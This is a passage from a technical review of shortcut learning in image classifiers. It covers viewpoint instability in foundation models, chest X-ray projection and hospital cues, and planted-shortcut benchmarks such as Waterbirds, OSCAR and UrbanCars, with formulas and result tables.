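Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for both kinds in nine foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that other systems build on. They measured how much a model's internal description of a picture changes when the camera moves slightly. For a view v, the instability score is

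ins(v) = (1/|N|) × Σ d(f(v), f(u)), summed over all u in N

where N is the set of neighbouring views, |N| is their number, f gives the model's description of a view and d is the distance between two descriptions. For each model, the researchers counted the top 3% of scores as unstable. They then sorted the unstable views into two clusters and took the tighter one to be the accidental views, since pictures that collapse to a line resemble each other.

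The table shows accuracy on rendered household objects and on CO3D. The first two rows are for CLIP without further training. For the other two, the researchers trained one extra layer to predict the labels.

| Model and test | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, household objects, correct label in top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| CLIP, CO3D, first answer | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
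| CLIP with trained layer, household objects | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| DINOv2 with trained layer, household objects | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% |

Accidental views contain some useful information, since CLIP's score on them was 3.0% but reached 63.2% with a trained layer. A thin line rules out sofas and lamps, and if most of the flat objects in the dataset are paintings, a classifier can reduce its error by learning to guess "painting". That guess may fail in another collection, where other flat objects may be more common. Some error is unavoidable, because no classifier can reliably tell a painting from a mirror by its edge.

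The sorting was also imperfect. On 2,000 views labelled by a person, the models' clusters agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time on average, and CLIP's only 68.8%. The accidental column therefore probably includes some views in which people would recognise the object.

The nine models agreed moderately about which views were accidental, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap for rare views was only 0.12. Geometry determines whether a view is accidental, while rarity depends on each model's training data. This dependence on training data may also explain why ViewFool's hard views caused so many classifiers to fail, since they were all trained on ImageNet.

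ViewFool and VIAT don't separate views in which the object is recognisable from views in which it isn't. The limits on the camera are meant to keep objects recognisable, but a full turn around a painting still includes edge-on views. Asking people to label the ImageNet-V pictures would show how much of the error is avoidable.

### Changing the picture instead of the network

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, leave the classifier unchanged and replace a difficult picture with a more typical one. Their method, FoCal, first makes several versions of the input. For a change of viewpoint, a generative model draws the object as it might look from other angles. FoCal then scores each version and gives the best one to the classifier:

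t* = argmin [γ₁E_CLIP(t(x)) + γ₂E_diff(t(x))], and the answer is f(t*(x))

Here x is the input picture, t is a transformation such as a new viewpoint, f is the classifier, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The two E terms are called energies and are lower for more typical pictures. The first is low when CLIP matches the picture to one category much more strongly than to the rest. The second measures how badly Stable Diffusion, an image generator, predicts noise added to the picture.

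On rendered objects, a fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy fell steeply as the viewpoints became harder, but stayed much steadier with FoCal. FoCal also improved accuracy on CO3D, where the researchers chose video frames with a low probability for the correct label. This selection favours any method that changes the picture, because few correct answers could become wrong. A full test would also include frames the classifier already gets right.

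Singhal and colleagues note that a change of viewpoint can't be undone exactly. A photograph of the back of a clock contains no information about its face, so the generative model has to invent one. They also point out that a classifier can give the same answer for every view and still be wrong.

Redrawing an image from a more familiar view can compensate for view overfitting, but it does not remove a viewpoint shortcut. For example, the classifier for the shop that photographs cups from above and bowls from the side may rely on the angle. If it does, and FoCal redraws every image from the side, the classifier will call every cup a bowl.

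### From a failing view to its cause

For each part of an object's surface, Leclerc and colleagues calculated the ResNet-18's accuracy on the renderings where that part was visible. The network had more trouble recognising a coffee mug when its inside could be seen. The mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on the drink, and that the missing coffee, rather than the viewpoint itself, caused the failure.

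They used only views that showed the inside of the mug, and filled it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture in only 20.7% of these views. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and more milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

Coffee is a shortcut here because an empty mug is still a mug. Without this experiment, the failure would have looked like view overfitting. The counterfactual images show that the liquid affects the network's answer, but the evidence comes from one network and one 3D model of a mug. Even in easy poses, the network recognised that model in only 13.4% of renderings, so the result is weak evidence about how strongly the network relies on coffee in photographs.

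The viewpoint can mislead a model. Michalkiewicz and colleagues give an example in which a vision-language model described a mattress seen from the front as a computer. They suggest that its training data contained many more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle. If so, the angle makes one label more likely, but the mattress may also look like a laptop from there.

The wrong labels can help distinguish these explanations. If a classifier has learned to link an angle with certain classes, its errors at that angle should favour those classes, even for objects that don't resemble them. Alcorn and colleagues found no such simple pattern. Across random poses of their 30 objects, Inception-v3 predicted 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and it gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with high confidence. But they didn't compare the wrong labels with the angles at which ImageNet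 usually shows each class, which would be a more direct test.

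## Chest X-rays: when the projection predicts the diagnosis

Hospitals take frontal chest X-rays in two ways. For a back-to-front image (posterior-anterior, or PA), the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector, and the rays enter through the back. For a front-to-back image (anterior-posterior, or AP), the rays enter through the chest and the detector is behind the back. Patients who can't stand usually get an AP image, often in bed with a portable machine. Because these patients tend to be sicker, the projection predicts disease.

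This makes the viewpoint a shortcut in the strict sense. View overfitting is unlikely, because large X-ray collections contain many images in both projections.

The projection is also easy to recognise. An organ's shadow is larger than the organ by a factor of D/(D − d), where D is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and d is the organ's distance from the detector. Suppose the heart is 5 cm from the detector in a PA image taken with D = 180 cm, and 15 cm from it in a portable AP image taken with D = 100 cm. The factors are 1.03 and 1.18, so the same heart looks about 14% wider in the AP image.

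### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a broader cue, the hospital where the X-ray was taken. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

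A DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in X-ray research, was trained to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

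To test this directly, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
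| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its performance on the Indiana images appeared to decline, but this is less certain because that test set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could often do so from a small part of the image, so covering the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient would not have hidden the source. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department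 (32.8%).

Projection probably contributed to these differences. About 80% of the Mount Sinai images with a record of the machine type were portable, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But Zech and colleagues didn't vary projection separately from the hospital, so their results can't show how much it mattered.

### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such classifiers learn.

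In their 2020 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues trained separate DenseNet-121 networks on two datasets. The web dataset combined positive images from publications and websites with negative images from NIH. Both kinds of image in the Valencia dataset came from one region of Spain, but from separate collections. Each network had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from its own dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other.

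Unfamiliar machines or image processing could explain part of this drop, so the researchers also edited images. When they replaced the left-right marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The reverse swap lowered the probability for a positive image from 99.995% to 98.7%. Both changes were much larger than nearly all of those from 1,000 random patch swaps. Framing was also a cue, since moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the score.

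Projection strongly predicted the label in the Valencia dataset, where 58.1% of images from the positive source were AP, compared with 4.7% from the negative source. Knowing only the projection would give an AUC of

1/2 + (0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise projection in one dataset could also recognise it in the other, with an AUC of at least 0.94. They warn that a shortcut based on such a feature could still work when a classifier is tested at a new hospital. For that to happen, the feature's link with the label also has to carry over. In the web dataset, the link was weaker and reversed, as AP images made up 26% of the positive source and 40% of the negative one. A classifier that had learned "AP means COVID-19" in Valencia would therefore have done worse on the web dataset.

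The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. The generators altered the lungs as well as markers and image borders, which suggests that real signs of disease were available too. But the generators changed everything that differed between the sources at once, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of the projection.

### Changing only the view

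Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator meant to show how a patient's X-ray would have looked in the other projection. They first trained it on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, then adapted it to 100,000 images from NIH.

An encoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers, z₀. During training, the program mixes z₀ with random noise z₁ in varying proportions:

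z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, with t between 0 and 1

A network v receives the mixture, the value of t and the patient's attributes c, which are view, sex, age and whether the image shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It learns to predict the direction from picture to noise by minimising the average of

‖v(z(t), t, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

The trained network can then change the view:

1. The encoder compresses the X-ray into z₀.
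2. The program follows the predicted direction from z₀ to noise in 200 small steps, using the patient's true attributes. The resulting noise should preserve whatever the attributes don't describe, such as the shape of the ribs.
3. The program switches the view from AP to PA or the reverse, and leaves sex, age and effusion as they were.
4. It follows the network's directions back from the same noise and decodes the result into a picture.

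### Ten levels of correlation

The researchers then trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect effusion in NIH images, using training sets with ten levels of correlation between view and disease. Each set had about 5,000 to 6,000 images. At the lowest level, effusion appeared in 9.9% of AP and 17.9% of PA images, so even this set was somewhat biased. At the highest level, the rates were 0.6% and 81.0%.

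The planted link is the reverse of the clinical one, in which AP images show sicker patients. This doesn't matter for testing the method, but the results don't show how strongly a classifier trained on ordinary hospital data relies on projection.

For each test image, the researchers compared the classifier's yes-or-no answer on the original with its answer on the version with the other view. The share of answers that differed, the change rate, rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. AUC on the original images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

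Some answers would change after any edit, because some scores lie close to the threshold. The researchers therefore also mirrored the originals, shifted them slightly or varied their colours, none of which changes the projection. Answers changed no more often after these random edits as the correlation grew. Without this control, the rise to 47% could have meant that strongly biased classifiers were more sensitive to any edit.

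The control doesn't account for traces the generator leaves in images, since the randomly edited images never passed through it. A stricter control would regenerate each image with its original view and measure the change rate again. But the researchers used the same generator at every level, so its traces alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

The change rate can also miss a shortcut. At the lowest level, a classifier could nearly double its risk estimate for a PA image, from 10% to 18%, without crossing the 50% threshold.

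Xing and colleagues say the method reveals shortcuts that ordinary accuracy misses when the test set has the same bias as the training set, but their AUCs don't demonstrate this. At the highest correlation level, view alone would give an AUC of about 0.96 on images with the training bias, so a classifier that relied on it should have scored very well. Instead, AUC fell as the correlation grew, which suggests that the correlation was weaker in the test images than in the training images. Ordinary testing would then have given some warning of a problem, but wouldn't have shown that the view caused it.

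### Three ways to reduce the reliance

In a second experiment, the researchers compared three ways to weaken the shortcut. *Upsampling* copies images from rare combinations of view and disease. *Ordinary augmentation* crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases images. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds versions of the images with the view changed. Each method doubled the training set. The AUCs in the table are for the strongest correlation, and the last three columns give change rates at the weakest, middle and strongest correlation levels.

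| Training | AUC, real images | AUC, view changed | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 0.703 | 0.531 | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Upsampling | 0.734 | 0.581 | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.714 | 0.528 | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.712 | 0.683 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

The 59.3% for the untreated classifier comes from a different run than the 47% above and has a standard deviation of 19.7 points across the five data splits.

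Ordinary augmentation failed because rotating or recolouring an AP image does not change its projection, just as small shifts left the stars and moons in their corners. Upsampling could do little at the strongest level, where the training set contained only 31 AP images with effusion, because copying these images many times balances the numbers without adding new patients.

Upsampling also makes effusion more common in training, which probably pushes more scores towards the threshold. This could explain upsampling's high change rate even at the weakest level, and it makes change rates a poor way to compare the methods. Counterfactual augmentation also did better on AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Changing the view lowered its AUC by 0.029, compared with 0.153 for upsampling.

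Counterfactual augmentation showed no sign of a benefit on real images, however. It raised the AUC by 0.009, far less than the variation between splits, and upsampling scored highest. A test on real images with equal effusion rates in both projections would show whether the lower reliance on view helps patients.

Training on generated images may also make a classifier better at reading generated images. According to the appendix, the researchers used one version of the generator for training and another for testing to prevent this from inflating the result, but the main text names the testing version for both purposes. Even if the appendix is right, the two versions share a design and NIH training images, so they may produce similar errors.

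### Checking the generator

A change in the classifier's answer is evidence of a shortcut only if the generator left the disease unchanged. Xing and colleagues checked this with a separate classifier for each attribute. After the generator changed the view, the view classifier identified the new projection in 99.6% of images, and the sex classifier still predicted the patient's original sex label in 94.8%. The effusion classifier matched the original label in only 72.6%.

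Much of that disagreement comes from the effusion classifier itself, which also makes mistakes on real images. Agreement was 80.7% when the generator changed only the patient's sex and 82.7% when it changed only the patient's age, so changing the view lowered agreement by about another 8 to 10 points. These figures appear to come from a version of the generator trained only on NIH images, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for the adapted version that tested the classifiers.

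Altered disease signs can't easily explain the main result. They would also change the answers of a classifier that detects effusion correctly, but the change rate was lowest where the correlation was weakest. They could still change an individual answer, so it is risky to treat a single changed answer as proof of a shortcut.

A realistic change of view sometimes has to change how the disease looks. Fluid collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands but spreads out behind the lung when the patient lies down. Converting a standing view to a lying one therefore means moving the fluid, which may make the effusion harder to see.

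If AP images often show bedridden patients with tubes and wires, the generator may also have learned to add these devices when it turns a PA image into an AP one. The researchers used X-rays from Brazil to test a version that also received a label for medical devices. The device classifier's output matched the original label in 66.8% of images after a change of view, compared with 78.6% after a change of effusion. Either the generator altered some devices or the classifier recognised them less reliably in the new view.

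To check further for bias in the measurements, the researchers trained separate effusion classifiers for AP and PA images, so that neither could use the projection as a cue. They also rescored edits that added or removed an effusion with six other classifiers. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, but the success rate of the researchers' own generator ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on the classifier. Comparisons between generators are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

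Finally, they tested whether a simple classifier could recover the original attributes from the noise from step 2. It recovered the view with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean that no trace remained. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden influences on both the attributes and the image, so the generated X-ray may differ from the one the patient would have had.

### When projection is useful evidence

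One could argue that a classifier is right to use the projection, because it reflects a judgement that the patient was too ill to stand, which is evidence of disease. Unlike the grey sheet behind a PlantVillage leaf, this cue has a medical basis and may hold at many hospitals.

Zech and colleagues accept that such cues may generalise but argue that they have limited clinical use. Their example is the chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the tube may do well on hospital records but miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency patient, who most needs the diagnosis.

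The doctor also usually knows that the patient is bedridden. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and AP images are three times as common among them as among the others. For a patient with an AP image, the odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the doctor has already made this adjustment and then multiplies the odds by a classifier's result that includes the same factor of three, the odds become 9:9, a probability of 50%, with no new evidence from the lungs.

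Whether a classifier should use projection as a cue depends on what its output means. If the output should report whether fluid is visible, projection should affect how the classifier interprets the image. For instance, it has to allow for the larger heart shadow in AP images. But projection should not count as evidence of fluid. If the output is a patient's overall risk, and no one adds the same information later, projection can be a legitimate input. The hospital then has to check that the link between projection and risk still holds when it buys new machines or changes who gets a portable X-ray.

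*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a classifier so that its pneumonia score doesn't reveal the projection. The scores for AP and PA images then have much more similar distributions. But if AP patients really do have pneumonia more often, an accurate classifier should give them higher scores on average. Forcing the distributions to match can therefore remove score differences that reflect real disease, along with those caused by the shortcut.

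Counterfactual augmentation is a narrower constraint, which requires only that the model give the same patient the same answer in either projection. AP patients can still have higher scores on average if their lungs show more disease. For an overall risk score, developers can enter the projection as a separate input to a second model, where a hospital can see its weight and adjust it. Developers can also report AUC separately for AP and PA images, since projection can't help rank patients who were all imaged in the same one.

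## Planted shortcuts: testing methods that find and remove them

Claims to have found a shortcut in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs are hard to check. An attribution map, which shows how much each pixel or region contributed to a model's output, may highlight the grass behind a cow. But nobody knows for certain whether the network used the grass, so there is no way to confirm that the map is correct.

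Researchers solve this by planting a cue themselves, as Suhail and Sethi did with their white squares, so they know what the cue is, where it lies and how often it matches the label. To check whether a method has removed the shortcut, they can make test pictures in which the cue is random. Because a network may ignore a planted cue, they first have to check that randomising it lowers the accuracy of an ordinary network.

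### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind, comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, about 95% of the birds are on the matching background.

Pairing two kinds of bird with two backgrounds gives four groups. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports how an ordinarily trained network performed on each.

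| Bird | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds | 12.5% | 77.0% |

The network's overall accuracy was 62.6%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, was 12.5%. A preference for answering "landbird" could explain the low score for waterbirds, but landbirds on water also scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network must be using the background.

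Worst-group accuracy also shows how much error remains after an improvement. Gowda and colleagues passed image features through a frozen part of a language model before classifying them. This raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 12.5% to 20.2%, a relative gain of about 61%, but the network still misclassified about four out of five of these birds.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so a group with few pictures has little influence. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

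min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, g is a group with n_g training pictures, ℓ is the loss on one picture, and the sum runs over the pictures in g.

Suppose a training set has 950 pictures in which bird and background match and 50 in which they conflict. A classifier that relies on the background has a loss of 0.1 on each matching group and 2.0 on each conflicting group. One that relies on the bird has a loss of 0.3 on every group. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.195 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, selects the first. The largest group loss is 2.0 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so group-robust training, which minimizes the largest group loss, selects the second.

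The training program gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies the weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal, the losses are those of the background classifier and η is 0.5, which is unusually large, one step raises the two conflicting groups' combined weight from 50% to 72%. Ordinary training would give these groups a weight of 5%.

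The method can fail if the network memorises its training pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the group weights no longer matter. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* therefore combines the objective with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

Group-robust training needs every training picture labelled with both the cue and the object, and it needs some pictures in each group. In the shop that photographs cups only from above and bowls only from the side, the group "cup from the side" is empty. That group has no loss to minimise, so the method can't correct the viewpoint shortcut or the view overfitting.

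### Clothes on photographs

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted three kinds of cue in one dataset. They took small grey pictures of clothes and shoes from Fashion-MNIST and pasted each at a random size, angle and position onto a CIFAR-10 photograph. The task was to name the item, out of ten classes. The cues were:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
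- the kind of scene in the background, such as pictures of ships behind one class of clothing
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set kept the same correlation, while in the other the cue was random and matched the class 10% of the time. At the 95% level, a classifier that used only the cue would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

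The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 20,000 pictures for each setting. As the correlation rose, accuracy went up on the first test and down on the second, most strongly for the square and the colour cast. They also tested the network on the item alone and on the cue alone. With the square, it did better on the cue, even when the square matched the class only half the time. With backgrounds and colour casts, the cue dominated only at high correlations.

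### Penalising attention outside the object

Dembinsky and colleagues used this dataset to test *explanation-guided training*, which uses a mask of the object to tell the network where the evidence should lie. The training program minimises

L = L_class + λ L_guide

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the guidance. They compared four versions of L_guide, two of which act on the attribution map.

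The map comes from the gradient, which measures how much the score for the correct class would change if a pixel changed slightly. The program ignores the sign of the changes and rescales the map to add up to 1. If M is the map and E is a mask with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, *Invariance* is

L_guide = Σ M(1 − E)

summed over all pixels. This is the share of attribution outside the object. If 70% of the map lies on the corner square and 30% on a shoe, the penalty is 0.7, and with λ = 0.5 it adds 0.35 to the loss. The second version, *Alignment*, rewards similarity between the map and the mask.

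The other two versions change the training pictures. *Sufficiency* also trains the network to classify the item on a plain background, a simple form of the background replacement used on ImageNet-9. *Uncertainty* covers the item with a disc and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.

The penalties on the map made the maps look better but did little to stop the network from using the cue. They raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, most clearly for corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds.

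Even the 1.6-point gain may be overstated. According to the main text, the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the random-cue test and then reported the gain on the same test, although the appendix mentions a validation set. The best of five noisy results will often beat the baseline even if the guidance has no effect.

A network can satisfy a penalty on its map without changing its decisions, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If the network's response to a red square stays flat over similar shades of red, the gradient there is close to zero, but removing the square could still change the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they compare the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

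Sufficiency removes the square or scene from some of the training pictures, so the network has to learn to classify them without it. The method helped less against the colour cast, because the tint also covers the item and stays there when the program removes everything else. Gowda and colleagues also found whole-picture tints hard to overcome. In their test, each CIFAR-10 class had a different tint, and language guidance raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 18.5%.

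Networks trained with Sufficiency also became better at classifying the item when it was shown alone. This is weaker evidence than the test with random cues, because the networks had been trained on pictures of the item alone.

The researchers also checked whether the maps identified the pixels the network used. They removed pixels in order of importance on the map and recorded how soon the network's answer changed. For backgrounds with a 95% correlation, Sufficiency made the network more accurate but lowered this score for all six ways of making maps. Maps of unguided networks can score well on this test by pointing to the corner square. An unguided map is therefore useful for finding a shortcut, and training the network to produce a neater map may hide the shortcut.

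### OSCAR: comparing three models

An auditor often has no mask and doesn't know where a cue lies. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, looks for the place by comparing three networks. The audited model may use a shortcut. The reference model learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, does not predict the label. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. OSCAR then works as follows:

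1. It makes an attribution map from each model for every test picture.
2. It divides each map into regions and ranks them by their average attribution.
3. It takes each region's median rank over all the pictures, which gives one ranking of regions per model.
4. It calculates how well the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing what both share with the reference model.
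5. It draws a map of how much each region contributes to that agreement.

The fourth step uses a partial correlation:

ρ = (r_TA − r_TR r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

T, A and R stand for the audited, attribute and reference models, and r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Suppose the audited and attribute models have a correlation of 0.6. If their correlations with the reference model are 0.8 and 0.75, ρ is 0, because the reference model accounts for all the agreement. If those correlations are 0.3 and 0.2, ρ is 0.58, which suggests a shortcut.

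Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR by planting a correlation instead of a cue. They selected 10,000 photographs of faces so that all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. The audited model had to recognise blond hair. They also planted a correlation between sex and fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, using only front-to-back images so that the projection could not act as another shortcut. A third test used brain scans. With a ResNet-50, or its three-dimensional version for the brain scans, ρ was about 0.9 or higher in all three tests.

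A useful test must also give a low value when there is no shortcut. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%, worst-group accuracy improved and ρ fell to near zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. The map for faces also shifted from the lower face towards the hair.

This is better evidence than showing that a network's features contain information about sex. A simple probe predicted sex from the features of the most biased face model with an AUC of 0.98 and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.97, even though the balanced model was much more accurate on the rare groups.

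The researchers then used OSCAR's maps to correct the model without retraining. They strengthened the network's final features in regions linked to the task and weakened them in regions linked to sex.

| Network and pictures | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% |
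| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% |

The faces were cropped so that hair, eyes and chin were always in roughly the same place. In X-rays, the fluid varies in position and signs of a patient's sex may be spread over much of the chest, so a single map for all pictures can't separate the fluid from those signs as easily.

OSCAR therefore needs pictures that line up, and would probably do badly on camera-trap pictures, where the animal can be anywhere in the frame. It can also miss a cue that the reference model uses. If both models rely on a hospital marker, the fourth step removes their agreement on it along with everything else they share.

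Its significance test also needs some caution. The researchers estimated chance agreement by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. But their usual maps came from the network's last layer, which for a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells before the program enlarges it. The regions outnumber these cells, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar values. Shuffling the regions independently makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

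### Several patterns in one dataset

OSCAR's median also hides a cue whose position varies from picture to picture. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the same three models on each picture separately.

Each picture gets two maps with 56 by 56 cells. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the reference model explains. The task map shows where it agrees with the reference model beyond what the attribute model explains. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds eight recurring patterns that can be added together to approximate every picture's pair of maps. The output is the eight patterns, the pictures most typical of each, and their error rates.

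Nine of the ten pictures most typical of one pattern in the face photographs showed men, eight showed blond people, and the network misclassified nine. Blond men were rare in its training data. The researchers chose to display the two patterns with the most errors, including this one, so it doesn't show what a typical pattern looks like.

A fairer test is whether the patterns can predict errors in new pictures. The researchers found the patterns and their error rates in half of the test pictures, then used them to rank the other half by risk. In all five datasets, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained clearly more than 20% of the errors. An auditor could use this ranking to decide which pictures to inspect first, although it doesn't show that a shortcut caused the errors.

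The researchers masked 12.5% of each picture to check whether the maps had found the shortcut. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds, using the maps of the recurring patterns. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

| Masked regions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 24.2 points |
| Strongest on shortcut map | 90.4% | 25.9 points |
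| Strongest on task map | 62.6% | 83.0 points |
| Random | 80.4% | 59.3 points |

The task map evidently marked the bird, but masking the regions on the shortcut map did not narrow the gap. This is unsurprising, because a mask of this size leaves most of the background visible. Masking the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network, and in two of those three, random masks or task masks did about as well.

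Changing features inside the network worked better. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions narrowed the gap on Waterbirds by 5.4 points for the ResNet-50 and by 9.7 points for a vision transformer. The control only weakened regions, using a shuffled shortcut map, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from strengthening task regions.

After five rounds, the transformer's gap had fallen from about 42 points to about 24, but the reference model's gap was 6. Anyone who can train a good reference model might therefore do better to use it than to repair the biased one. The audit is more useful if the biased model can't be replaced, or if there is too little balanced data to train a reference accurate enough for everyday use.

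The maps are also easy to misread. They multiply two numbers that measure how far each model ranks a region above or below expectation. Two negative numbers give a positive product, so a region can stand out because both models give it unusually little attention.

Both methods require the auditor to suspect an attribute and have labels for it, so neither finds a completely unknown shortcut. The maps then help find where the attribute affects the network. To identify candidate attributes, Achara and colleagues suggest methods that search for groups of pictures with many errors. The auditor could then check the candidates one at a time.

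### Two shortcuts at once

Checking attributes one at a time can be misleading if a picture contains more than one shortcut, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a second object to the right and a background. The task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as pickup trucks.

In 95% of training pictures, the background matches the car, such as an alley behind a sedan. A second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the car in 95% of pictures, independently of the background. Both cues match in 90.25% of pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

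The two-cue calculation from the first section shows why removing one cue can strengthen another. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time. The log-odds weights are 2.94 for the background, 2.94 for the second object and 2.20 for the car's shape, so any two cues together outweigh the third. On pictures where only the second object is misleading, the classifier is right whenever it reads the car's shape correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. If a remedy removes the background cue, the second object outweighs the car's shape, and accuracy on the same pictures falls to zero.

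Real networks showed a milder version of this effect. The researchers tested Just Train Twice, a method that needs no cue labels during training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from its level on ordinary pictures when one or both cues were misleading. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

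| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Train twice, first network 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| Train twice, first network 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With one epoch, the second network relied less on the background and slightly more on the object, but with two epochs the pattern reversed. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this, because results on images where both cues were misleading improved either way. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each cue.

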